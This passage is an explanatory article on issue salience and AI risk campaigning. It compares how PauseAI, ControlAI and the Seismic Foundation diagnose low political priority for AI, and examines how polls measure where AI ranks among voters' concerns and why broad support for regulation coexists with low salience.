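# Issue Salience and AI Risk Campaigning

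## What issue salience is and what AI risk campaigns claim about it

Issue salience is the weight people give a political issue relative to other issues they care about, whichever side they take on it. The term comes from research on elections, where scholars first used it for the importance individual voters attach to different issues when judging candidates (Wlezien, 2003, *On the Salience of Political Issues*). Political scientists now also use it to explain why governments sometimes leave popular policies alone, and why a small group that cares a great deal can beat a large group that cares little.

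That puzzle matters to AI risk campaigns, which are organised public efforts to restrict AI development because it might end in catastrophe or human extinction. Campaigners believe most people already want AI slowed down or regulated, but governments have done little of what the campaigners ask. Low salience is one possible reason. Some campaigners think it is the main one, while others point to different obstacles.

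### Salience, awareness, concern, position and intensity

In voting models, an issue's salience is the weight a voter gives it when choosing between candidates. In the version Wlezien sets out, a voter measures the gap between her own position and a candidate's on each issue, multiplies each gap by the issue's weight, and adds up the results. She prefers the candidate with the smaller total. Each voter's weights add up to one, so an issue can gain weight only if something else loses it.

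A hypothetical voter cares about living costs (weight 0.95) and AI (weight 0.05). Candidate A stands 1 unit away from her on living costs and 8 units away on AI. Candidate B stands 2 units away on living costs and agrees with her completely on AI. A's weighted distance from her is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.35, and B's is 0.95 × 2 = 1.90, so she votes for A, the closer candidate, despite A's AI policy. If the weight on AI rises to 0.2 and the weight on living costs falls to 0.8, the distances become 2.4 for A and 1.6 for B, and she switches to B even though her opinion about AI has not changed.

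Writers do not always use the word this carefully. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. In arguments about AI, salience is particularly easy to confuse with four other things.

Awareness means having heard of a risk at all. Someone who has never come across the idea that advanced AI could wipe out humanity has no awareness of that risk, however much they might worry if they had. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, write that most of the lawmakers they meet have never had anyone explain it to them. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.)

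Concern is the worry people report when asked. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. A person can give that answer sincerely and then not think about AI again until the next poll. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) reports a poll in which 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but 6% put AI among their top two issues.

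A person's position on an issue is the side they take. If a pollster asks whether governments should halt work on the most advanced AI systems, yes and no are both positions, but the pollster can't tell from either answer whether the issue would affect the person's vote.

Intensity is willingness to act. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti and his co-authors write for, has about 180,000 email subscribers. When it asks them to contact their lawmakers, around 2%, or some 3,600 people, do so. About 2,000 supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small actions. All of these people cared enough to join a mailing list about superintelligence, so the share of the general public willing to act must be far lower.

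Intensity and salience tend to go together. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison explain in Good Authority (2024) that people who care deeply about an issue are more likely to contact officials, join protests and give money. They use the term "issue public" for a minority that follows one issue closely and votes or acts on it. But someone may rank AI above every other issue and never do more than vote, while someone who worries more about rent may take thirty seconds to send a ready-made email about AI.

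### What the campaigns say is missing

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) until developers know how to do it safely and under democratic control. In its *Theory of Change*, the group first rules out two explanations for why no pause has happened yet: a lack of concerned experts and a lack of public support. By its account, most people already want AI slowed down.

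PauseAI sees race dynamics as the main obstacle to slowing down AI. The company with the best model can charge much more for it, and the country that leads gains economic and strategic power, so a politician who fully understood the danger might still refuse to slow down AI at home. For this reason, PauseAI wants an international treaty or, failing that, a halt imposed through the few firms that the AI chip supply depends on. The other two obstacles it names are a lack of urgency, because people underestimate how fast AI is improving, and the difficulty people have taking in how bad things could get.

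That list does not name salience, although it includes a lack of urgency, which is close. Urgency, as PauseAI describes it, depends on a belief about timing, and a voter could expect superintelligence within three years and still vote on immigration. Other statements from the movement are closer to a salience argument. In a 2026 case for its own work, PauseAI argues that visible, organised constituencies change what is politically feasible for policymakers, including those the arguments have already convinced. PauseAI UK describes its purpose as turning "loose public concern into a focused political force". PauseAI US, a separate organisation, writes that the public mood "needs to catch up to the stakes". "Mood" here probably means something other than support, since the movement also claims that public support is already there. People can agree with a proposal without feeling that it is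 pressing, which is the distinction between position and salience.

ControlAI, which seeks an international prohibition on superintelligence, diagnoses the problem differently. Miotti and colleagues call basic awareness "the primary bottleneck" to getting a prohibition. They say politicians and the public do not know that leading figures in AI fear extinction, because experts who fear it have mostly not said so plainly. They report that a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone's support. In a summary of its work, ControlAI (2026) describes an "awareness gap" among decision-makers and the public, and treats closing it as the necessary first step for any meaningful action.

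Miotti and colleagues want this awareness to be widespread, because a government will ignore a demand from one small faction. They also want it to be specific, because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and they think only people who see human survival at stake will resist the pressure to settle for half-measures.

Salience appears later in ControlAI's plan. Miotti and colleagues put their chance of success at about 10% on a budget of $50 million a year, an estimate they describe as mostly gut feeling. One hurdle they considered, listed in a footnote, is making the issue one of the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries. So they believe awareness is the part most obviously missing now, but not that it is enough, and they think the next problem with the public is getting people to act.

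The clearest claim about salience comes from the Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI and tries to mobilise it. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, argue that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks AI low among the problems it cares about. They say that when an issue ranks low, elites and institutions settle the policy with little regard for any popular mandate. In the United States, those elites currently include a powerful technology lobby and a sympathetic administration, so in their view faster development is the default result. Raising the issue's salience would create what they call "policy demand", which politicians would have a reason to meet.

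Concern and salience are different things, so this and the foundation's publicity from the same year can both be true, even though they can seem to contradict each other. In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, founder Sander Volten says that AI "already is a matter of public concern".

### Why these are different claims

ControlAI and Seismic differ on what happens once a legislator fully believes a briefing on extinction risk from AI. If ControlAI is right, the hardest part is over, and enough briefings, together with a public that has heard the same message, should produce policy. On the Seismic view, the legislator may agree and sign a statement, then go back to working on housing because no voter will punish her for doing so. If race dynamics are the real obstacle, she might hesitate even when voters are angry, for fear that another country would continue developing AI.

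*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, distinguishes two of these routes. In the "belief funnel", policymakers move from having heard that serious people see a problem to pushing for safety even when it somewhat hurts their own interests. In the "public incentive funnel", public salience makes inaction politically damaging. The essay treats the two as mostly independent. The head of CeSIA thinks the belief funnel is the one that has barely started, but acknowledges having a stake in the matter because the think tank briefs policymakers.

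The disagreement affects what campaigners should say. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that AI has been widely covered since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, including many reports of extinction warnings, but no mass mobilisation has followed. They conclude that campaigners should talk about harms that affect people more directly, such as lost jobs and dangers to children. ControlAI would reply that most people still have not heard the extinction warning in plain terms. Miotti and colleagues think that a vague dislike of AI is not enough and can even do harm.

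The Argument's poll is some evidence against the awareness theory, at least for voters. A quarter of them thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and it is hard to describe those people as simply unaware. The evidence isn't decisive, because someone who knew very little about the subject beforehand could still tick "likely" when a pollster raised it. The poll also doesn't show what legislators have heard.

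### Which obstacle binds

Each campaign makes a claim about what economists call a binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would change the outcome even if the other obstacles remained. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) used this idea to build a method for choosing economic reforms. Because a struggling economy has more distortions than any government can fix at once, they advise starting with the one where a slight reduction would improve welfare most, leaving aside any knock-on effects.

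Removing an economy's most glaring distortion may do little for growth if something else is limiting it. Hausmann and colleagues give the example of a very high tax on foreign borrowing. If firms see nothing worth investing in, abolishing the tax will do almost nothing for growth, because a lack of access to savings was not what held the economy back.

A political goal can also face several obstacles at once. If a treaty requires both voters who care and rival powers willing to sign, securing only one won't produce a treaty, so neither obstacle is the binding constraint by itself.

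A simple model shows why low salience is at least a plausible candidate. Suppose a share *s* of the electorate votes on an issue, and a share *p* of those voters favours the policy. A politician who backs the policy gains *sp* of the vote and loses *s*(1 − *p*). The difference is

net votes = *s*(2*p* − 1)

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any poll.

| Scenario | *s* | *p* | Net gain (percentage points) |
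|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 70% | 0.4 |
| More support | 1% | 80% | 0.6 |
| More salience | 5% | 70% | 2.0 |
| Both | 5% | 80% | 3.0 |

Persuading another tenth of these voters adds 0.2 points to the politician's net gain, while raising the share who vote on the issue from 1% to 5% adds 1.6 points. The net gain can never exceed *s*, so even if all of the 1% came to favour the policy, the politician would gain only one point, which would hardly matter outside a very close race.

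In this model, one extra percentage point of salience is worth more than one extra point of support only while *s* is less than *p* minus 50%. With support at 70%, the advantage disappears once a fifth of the electorate votes on the issue. If support is below half, raising salience loses the politician votes. The formula leaves out how hard each change is to achieve. Raising salience from 1% to 5% means getting five times as many people to vote on AI, which could easily be harder than winning over another tenth of those who already do.

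When PauseAI says that public support is not the problem, it is in effect claiming that *p* is already high, while Seismic claims that *s* is low. Public awareness would work partly by raising *s*, since people can't vote on a danger they have never heard of. The formula leaves out lawmakers' awareness, because a convinced lawmaker might act without any electoral reward. It also leaves out lobbying, campaign money and the fear of falling behind a rival country, any of which could outweigh a gain of two or three points.

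Its most misleading feature may be *p*, the share of support among people who vote on the issue, which a poll of everyone doesn't measure. Kustov and Dennison give the example of American gun control, which has majority support in polls, but legislation meets opposition from small, highly motivated groups. Hill (2022) argues that candidates sometimes favour an intense minority over a less intense majority because they can be more certain of winning the votes of people who care intensely.

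Senators' voting records fit this account. *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (2018) reports that as re-election approaches, Democratic senators shift towards gun owners' views and Republican senators towards environmental ones, if they are running again and the minority in their state is of intermediate size. The approach of an election makes no difference on reproductive rights, where both sides have committed minorities. In the model, *p* is then close to one half and the net gain is close to zero, however large *s* becomes.

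The same could happen with AI. Suppose 70% of the public favours restrictions, but only 40% of the people who vote on the issue do, perhaps because those whose jobs or investments depend on AI pay the closest attention. If *s* is 1%, a politician who backs restrictions loses 0.2 points. If *s* rises to 5% and those voters split the same way, the loss grows to 1 point.

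## How public priorities are measured and where AI ranks

The model in the previous section depends on *s*, the share of the electorate that votes on an issue. Pollsters cannot observe *s*, so they ask people what matters to them. In American polls from 2026, the share of people treating AI as a leading issue ranges from under 0.5% to 35%, mostly because the questions took different forms.

### The most-important-problem question

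Political scientists usually measure salience with the most-important-problem question. In July, the American polling company Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The interviewer offers no list of answers, and Gallup sorts the replies into categories such as "Immigration" or "Healthcare".

How Gallup sorts answers into categories affects the ranking. In July, 28% of Americans named the government or poor leadership, the largest single category, while no economic category got more than 11%. But Gallup splits economic answers among eleven categories, including inflation, taxes and wages, and puts most complaints about politicians into one. Together, the economic categories also came to 28%. Sorting can't be the whole reason politics ranks so high in the United States, though. Gallup polled about 1,000 people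 in each of 107 countries in 2025, and politics came first in only nine of them, including the United States, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

People can also give more than one answer, despite the word "most". Gallup's July percentages add up to 133%, so the average person named about 1.3 problems. Someone who says "prices and taxes" counts once under each heading and once in the economic total. The more answers a pollster accepts, the higher every issue scores. The report *2026* covers a December 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the institute NORC. People could name up to five priorities for the government, and 44% named immigration and 41% health care. In Gallup's January poll, the figures were 10% and 5%. The questions differed slightly, since a priority for government isn't the same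 as a problem, but the number of answers allowed must account for much of the difference.

Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology." In Gallup's running table, that category stood at 1% in April, below 0.5% from May to July, and at 1% again in August and September. In Gallup's detailed July results, it accounted for about three of 1,200 people, after weighting. Some of them may have meant social media or automation, so the number who named AI could be even lower.

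### Importance and bad conditions

In 2005 Wlezien argued that the most-important-problem question mixes up how important an issue is to people with how bad conditions are at the moment. A mother may care most about her children's health but, while they are well, name a leaking roof as her biggest problem. If one of them falls ill, her answer will change even though her priorities haven't.

Gallup's 2026 figures contain movements of this kind. Fewer than 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East in February, 8% did in April, and 3% did in July. Mentions of fuel prices rose from under 0.5% in February to 4% in May and June, then halved. Conditions probably got worse, and then people either got used to them or turned to other problems. It is less likely that Americans began to care about peace and cheap petrol in the spring and lost much of that concern by the summer. The answers alone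 don't show how much of the change was in conditions and how much was in the weight people gave the issue.

*Measuring Issue Salience in British Elections* (Johns 2010) examined the competing ways people can interpret "most important issue". A retired man might honestly call immigration the most important issue for Britain but choose a party for its pensions policy, so his answer would be little help in predicting his vote. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) tested whether asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" changes the answers. They found the answers largely alike, so pollsters can't remove the difficulty by changing that word.

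Wlezien's criticism applies especially to AI because the catastrophe that campaigners warn about has not happened. Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable in 2030 can still name inflation as the biggest problem facing the country today. A score of 1% is therefore weaker evidence of indifference for AI than for an issue like crime, where people can already see the harm.

That leaves open whether many people have concerns about AI that the question's wording fails to capture. Surveys can test this by asking about priorities instead of problems, and by naming AI so that respondents don't have to think of it themselves.

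### Lists and forced choices

In May, the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts which issue Congress should make a top priority, for its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). Only 1% chose AI from the 23 options, compared with 16% for inflation and the cost of living and 15% for government corruption. When Navigator added people's second choices, AI rose to 2%.

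This question should have let people say AI was very important even if they didn't yet see it as a problem, but hardly anyone said so. The test is imperfect because, if Jennings and Wlezien are right, people who are asked about an "issue" answer with a problem anyway. But it does rule out the simplest explanation for AI's low score in Gallup's poll, that people didn't think to mention it.

When a poll asks respondents to choose from a list of issues, the share choosing each one depends partly on what else is listed. Between February and May, the share of Navigator's respondents choosing "threats to democracy" fell from 23% to 12%. Over the same period, Navigator added seven options, including election integrity, which got 5%, and reining in government overreach, which got 6%. Those two shares and the remaining 12% add up to the original 23%. Navigator also changed the districts it polled,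 so the match could be partly luck, but many voters with the same worry probably spread their choices across more options. Splitting AI into "AI and jobs", "AI and children" and "AI safety" could similarly reduce the share for each, although AI's share is already small.

In June, Echelon Insights (2026), a polling firm with Republican founders, asked voters to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a shorter list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, for a combined 4%. Taxes and drug abuse also totaled 4%, the environment totaled 6%, and cost of living led with 46%.

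More voters named AI as their second most important issue than as their first. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. The figures of 2%, 4% and 6% come from different lists of issues and different groups of voters, so they don't show a trend. All three pollsters found that fewer than one in ten voters put AI in their top two.

AI also ranked near the bottom when the Pew Research Center asked registered voters an open-ended question in July about which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss. Economic issues got 29%, government ethics and reform 9%, and immigration 7% (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Pew listed only answers given by at least 4% of voters, and AI was not among them. Voters could have named AI even if they didn't think it was doing any damage yet.

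The choice between open questions and lists seems to matter less for issues at the top. Napolitan News Service (2025), which uses an AI tool to sort voters' open answers, reports that economic issues consistently come first in both formats. A pollster's decisions about wording and categories have more effect on an issue that a handful of people mention, because its score depends on only a few answers.

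### Ratings

People are much more likely to call AI important when they can rate each issue separately. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults in October, 35% said AI was among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That compares with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

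Those five figures add up to 337%, so on average each person counted more than three of the five issues as among the most important. People could call AI important without ranking any other issue lower. In Wlezien's voting model, by contrast, one issue can gain importance only if another loses it.

Pew's results show how much the question format matters, even with the same pollster and the same kind of respondent. In July, 29% of registered voters named an economic issue as the one they most wanted candidates to discuss. In October, 84% rated the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Growing concern about the economy over those three months is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

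Some groups also give higher ratings to most issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues in Gallup's October ratings. A high rating for one issue can therefore partly reflect who is answering and how readily they call any issue important. This tendency has less effect in a forced choice, because everyone picks the same number of issues.

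The table compares the main poll results. The polls cover different groups (all adults, voters, or likely voters in competitive districts), so small differences between rows mean little.

| Poll, 2026 | What people had to do | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Name the most important problem in their own words | 1% (computers and technology) | 30% (government) |
| Navigator Research, May | Pick one priority from 23 | 1% | 16% (inflation) |
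| Navigator Research, May | Pick two | 2% | 30% (inflation) |
| Echelon Insights, June | Pick one issue from 16 | 1% | 29% (cost of living) |
| Echelon Insights, June | Pick two | 4% | 46% (cost of living) |
| AP-NORC, October | Say whether each issue is among the most important | 35% | 85% (economy) |

The leading issue beats AI by 29 to 1 in Echelon's first-choice question, but by less than 2.5 to 1 in AP-NORC's ratings. The simplest explanation is that many people think AI matters, but nearly all of them think something else matters more. These people are an opportunity for a campaign because they already take AI seriously, but a politician wouldn't yet expect to lose their votes over it.

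The 35% figure is also not especially high for this kind of question. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 4 in 10 registered voters told AP-NORC that investigating the Trump administration should be a high priority for Congress, while about 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living.

### What voters said in November

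In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters in the November 3 midterm elections said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy. That leaves around 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including immigration, health care, the war and AI.

Data centres, the large computer facilities that run AI systems, ranked far higher in another survey. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. In October, 30% of registered voters had told Gallup that data centre construction was extremely important to their vote, which EconoTimes compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

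These are again ratings, so a voter can call several factors major. Even so, "over half" is high for anything to do with AI, and it is hard to defend a blanket claim that voters don't care about AI. It is less clear how much this helps an AI risk campaign. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes local critics who object to noise, lower property values, higher utility bills and heavy use of energy and water. A company could meet many of those objections by building somewhere else and paying for its own power, and still train the same AI system.

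### AI worries under other headings

The 1% for technology could miss some people whose main worry comes from AI. A voter who is angry about a data centre might tell Gallup that the country's biggest problem is electricity bills. Gallup would probably count that answer under the cost of living, and the published table wouldn't show any connection with AI. A translator who has lost work to a chatbot might say "jobs", and a parent worried about AI companions might give an answer that goes under "Children's needs".

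Gallup's figures limit how large this hidden group can be. In July, 1% of Americans named unemployment or jobs, fewer than 0.5% named children's needs, and nobody named energy. Even if every one of those answers was really about AI, which is very unlikely, adding them to the technology category would bring the total to only about 2%. The same calculation for June, when 3% named jobs and 1% named energy, gives roughly 5%.

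The cost of living category could include more concern about data centres, because 11% of people named it in July. Only Gallup's original notes of their answers could show how many meant power bills, and how many of those blamed data centres. Groceries, rent and petrol must account for a good part of the 11%.

Trippenbach and colleagues think concern about AI can grow through worries about jobs and children, because people already care about both. But a translator worried about losing work might be satisfied with unemployment benefits or retraining, and a parent might be satisfied with an age limit on chatbots. If a pollster counted both as AI voters, the total would correctly include people concerned about AI but overstate the demand for limits on the most advanced systems.

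### Sampling error on a very small share

Campaigners who want to raise the salience of AI will look for signs that they are succeeding, and a move from 1% to 2% sounds like a doubling. In a poll of 1,000 people it is a move from 10 people to 20. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on a share *p* among *n* people is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. The formula is a little crude when so few people give a particular answer. An exact calculation puts the true share between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

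Polls are less precise than simple random samples because pollsters weight some respondents more heavily than others to match the population. Gallup gives a margin of ±4 points for its July sample of 1,200, including this design effect. A simple random sample of that size would have a maximum margin of about 2.8 points, so Gallup's margin is roughly 1.4 times as large. For a 1% result in a sample of 1,000, the same factor raises the margin from 0.6 to about 0.9 points, which is almost as large as the result itself.

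A comparison between two polls is even less certain, since both contain errors. If AI rose from 1% to 2% between two polls of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change would be about 1.1 points before accounting for design effects and about 1.5 points after, so the apparent doubling could easily be due to chance. A rise from 1% to 3% would be more convincing, because the two-point change would exceed its margin of error, which is about 1.7 points after design effects.

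Rounding also makes small changes hard to interpret. Gallup prints an asterisk for any share below 0.5%, and 1% for any share from 0.5% to just under 1.5%. So a change from an asterisk to 1% could be a rise from 0.4% to 0.6%, or two more people in a thousand.

Mentions of AI in Gallup's recent polls rose from under 0.5% in May, June and July to 1% in August and September. Pooling the three low months and the two higher ones gives better evidence of a change than comparing any two polls, because the samples are larger. Chance would be a fairly unlikely explanation if the averages before rounding were 0.3% and 1%, but it could easily explain a difference between 0.4% and 0.6%. Either way, the rise is smaller than 1.5 points, and mentions of the Middle East war moved by more than that in a single month.

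A campaign might make real progress that these measures don't detect. Suppose it raised the share of Americans who put AI first by half, from 1% to 1.5%. That would be more than a million additional adults, but a single poll of 1,000 people would probably miss the change. Ratings are better for detecting change, since more people give a positive answer. With samples like AP-NORC's in October, a rise of more than about five points from 35% would be distinguishable from sampling noise. It is less clear what such a rise would mean for votes, since people readily call issues important.

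### What congressional staff think voters care about

Politicians respond to what they believe voters want, and they may not believe the polls. For *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, the congressional news outlet Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues they thought would matter most to Americans in the November 2026 elections. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the rising cost of living, 74% the economy and 37% health care.

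Democratic and Republican staff differed little on AI (7% and 5%) but widely on health care (55% and 20%). Energy got 14% overall and 19% among Republicans, and some of those staff may have been thinking of data centres' effect on power bills.

The 6% is a share of staff, not their estimate of how many voters cared about AI. The other 94% of these congressional advisers left AI out when they listed the issues they expected to matter most. Their judgement fits the polls that make voters choose between issues. It fits less well with the exit polls on data centres, although an issue can be a major factor for many voters without being in the top three for most of them.

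The survey partly supports the Seismic Foundation's account of why a persuaded legislator might still do nothing, since her own staff would be unlikely to tell her that the election depended on AI. It didn't measure how worried the staff are, so it doesn't count against ControlAI's view that briefing legislators can work without pressure from voters.

### The Seismic Foundation's five-country survey

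Most of these readings are American, but the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. Earlier surveys, including one from 2019, also found low salience for the risks of AI, although AI has become far more prominent in the news since then.

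AI ranked low even though only 31% of respondents were confident that it would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average about its negative effects.

Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI was "holding steady", with around 60% of people concerned in various polls, including the foundation's survey and a 2023 British government survey. Some advocates have instead cited the foundation's survey as showing that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, which would be bad news for campaigns that spent those years warning about the danger.

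The two accounts can't both be right if they refer to the same question. The foundation did its fieldwork in June 2025, so anyone claiming a two-year fall must be comparing it with an earlier poll. A change in wording alone could produce a large gap, since people who say they are "concerned" about something may not say they are "very worried" about it. Without two matching questions, there is no good reason to believe that the figure fell from 67% to 36%, and the foundation's researchers don't describe such a fall. Their word "steady" also deserves some caution, because it too rests on comparing separate polls.

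## Why broad support for AI regulation coexists with low priority

In September 2026, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. A few months earlier, 6% of voters had put AI among their top two issues. This 80-point difference is one measure of the support-priority gap, which compares the share who favour a policy when asked with the share who rank its issue among their top concerns. Campaigners tend to see a large majority that nobody has mobilised yet, but people may also give AI low priority because they hold their opinions about it loosely, which would make them much harder to mobilise.

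### What Americans agree with

The 86% figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey funded by the university. In it, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

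AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults that month about the speed of AI development. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) choosing "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Associated Press and NORC probably funded this survey, as they did a similar one a year earlier (AP-NORC, 2025).

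Many people who support a pause on AI development when a pollster proposes one apparently prefer a milder option when it is offered. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

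The AI Policy Institute, which uses polling to inform policymakers, came closer to asking about a ban on superintelligence. In its June survey of 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. A treaty is popular too. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 77% of adults surveyed in February favoured the United States working towards "an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs".

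### Agreement costs the respondent nothing

People can tell a pollster they favour AI safety rules without having to pay for them or give up anything else they want. If that explains most of the high support, support should fall when poll questions include a cost or trade-off.

Support for AI regulation hasn't fallen much so far when polls set it against faster development or innovation. In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on keeping the United States ahead in technology, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted speed even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports almost the same split in a Quinnipiac poll, where 81% chose safety and 14%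 chose staying at the forefront of innovation. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) adds that voters agreed on little about who should do the regulating. Neither Fox nor the Special Competitive Studies Project is an obvious ally of AI risk campaigns, so friendly wording is unlikely to explain all of these results.

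Most of these pollsters presented slower AI development as the downside of regulation, but many people wouldn't mind that. The 64% who think AI is developing too fast would see it as a benefit.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked a more demanding question: whether 2,702 registered voters would choose stricter AI rules or protecting America's lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules. Most voters in the firm's survey a year earlier had wanted to keep that lead, so at least some people were giving up something they valued. But the loss would fall on the country and not directly on their own household. Support could be different if the question mentioned a delayed medical treatment or a smaller pension.

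A conjoint experiment measures more directly how much an issue affects votes. Researchers show people pairs of invented candidates whose party, tax policy, AI policy and other features vary at random, and ask which one they would vote for. If candidates who back AI restrictions win 53% of their match-ups and candidates who oppose them win 47%, the average effect of the AI policy is 6 points. The researchers can compare this with the effect of belonging to the respondent's party or proposing a tax cut. The method would still overstate the effect of AI policy, because everyone in the experiment reads the candidates' AI policies and few voters in a real election would.

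The trade-off polls described here asked people to choose between positions on AI and no other issue, so the results show which side people take but not how many votes AI would change.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Some people who answer a survey question about AI may never have thought about it before. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans several times over four years. The political scientist Philip Converse wrote in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question changed back and forth without any pattern. He concluded that a minority had stable opinions on the role of government in housing and electric power, and that the rest answered more or less as if they were flipping a coin. He later called such answers "non-attitudes".

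Other researchers thought this was too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability. In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever ones come to mind.

Coin-flipping by itself can't explain the AI results, because it pulls a poll towards 50%. If a share *r* of people answer at random and a share *p* of everyone else favours a policy, then

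measured support = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*/2

Suppose 40% of the people who answered the treaty question had no opinion and picked an answer at random. For total support to reach 77%, about 95% of the others would have to favour the treaty. People without an opinion inflate support only if they lean towards "favour". This is quite possible, since people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, and the AI Policy Institute used an agree/disagree format for its question about smarter-than-human AI. If nine in ten of the people with no opinion on the treaty said "favour", support among the rest would be about 68%.

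The best test would be to ask the same people the same question months apart, as Converse did. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, name the lack of high-quality tracking studies as a gap in the research. Quinnipiac asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the totals barely changed. But the totals would also stay the same if equal numbers of people switched in each direction.

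Less direct evidence is mixed. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans expected harmful unintended outcomes from using AI in science and technology, and 51.7% expected valuable ones. At least 21% must have expected both, which fits Zaller and Feldman's account better than Converse's. Wording also matters a great deal. A poll covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used "could", while the 27% in The Argument's poll thought extinction was "likely". Both figures may be accurate, but campaigners give very different pictures of the public depending on which one they quote.

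However, opinions about AI risk have shifted in ways that random answers would not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Liberals must have been reacting to something, even if it was only what politicians they trust were saying.

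### What happens when people hear both sides

Few pollsters give respondents a reason to oppose AI regulation. University of Maryland researchers did so in a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. They briefed respondents on a proposal to make AI programs pass tests before anyone could use them for major decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, then had them read five arguments for the proposal and five against. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports that experts from each side had reviewed the material to make sure it was balanced and included the strongest arguments.

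Most respondents to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found arguments on both sides convincing. Between 77% and 84% said so of each supporting argument, and between 59% and 69% of each opposing one. After evaluating the arguments, 79% favoured the proposal. Support was lowest among independents (63%), who had also heard the least about AI. Of these, 46% had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments. This is some evidence against the idea that uninformed people inflate the total, although independents differ from party supporters in other ways too.

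In February 2026, the researchers asked another sample about similar proposals without giving any arguments. The table shows the share in favour each time.

| Proposal | With arguments, 2025 | Without arguments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before AI can make major decisions | 79% | 78% |
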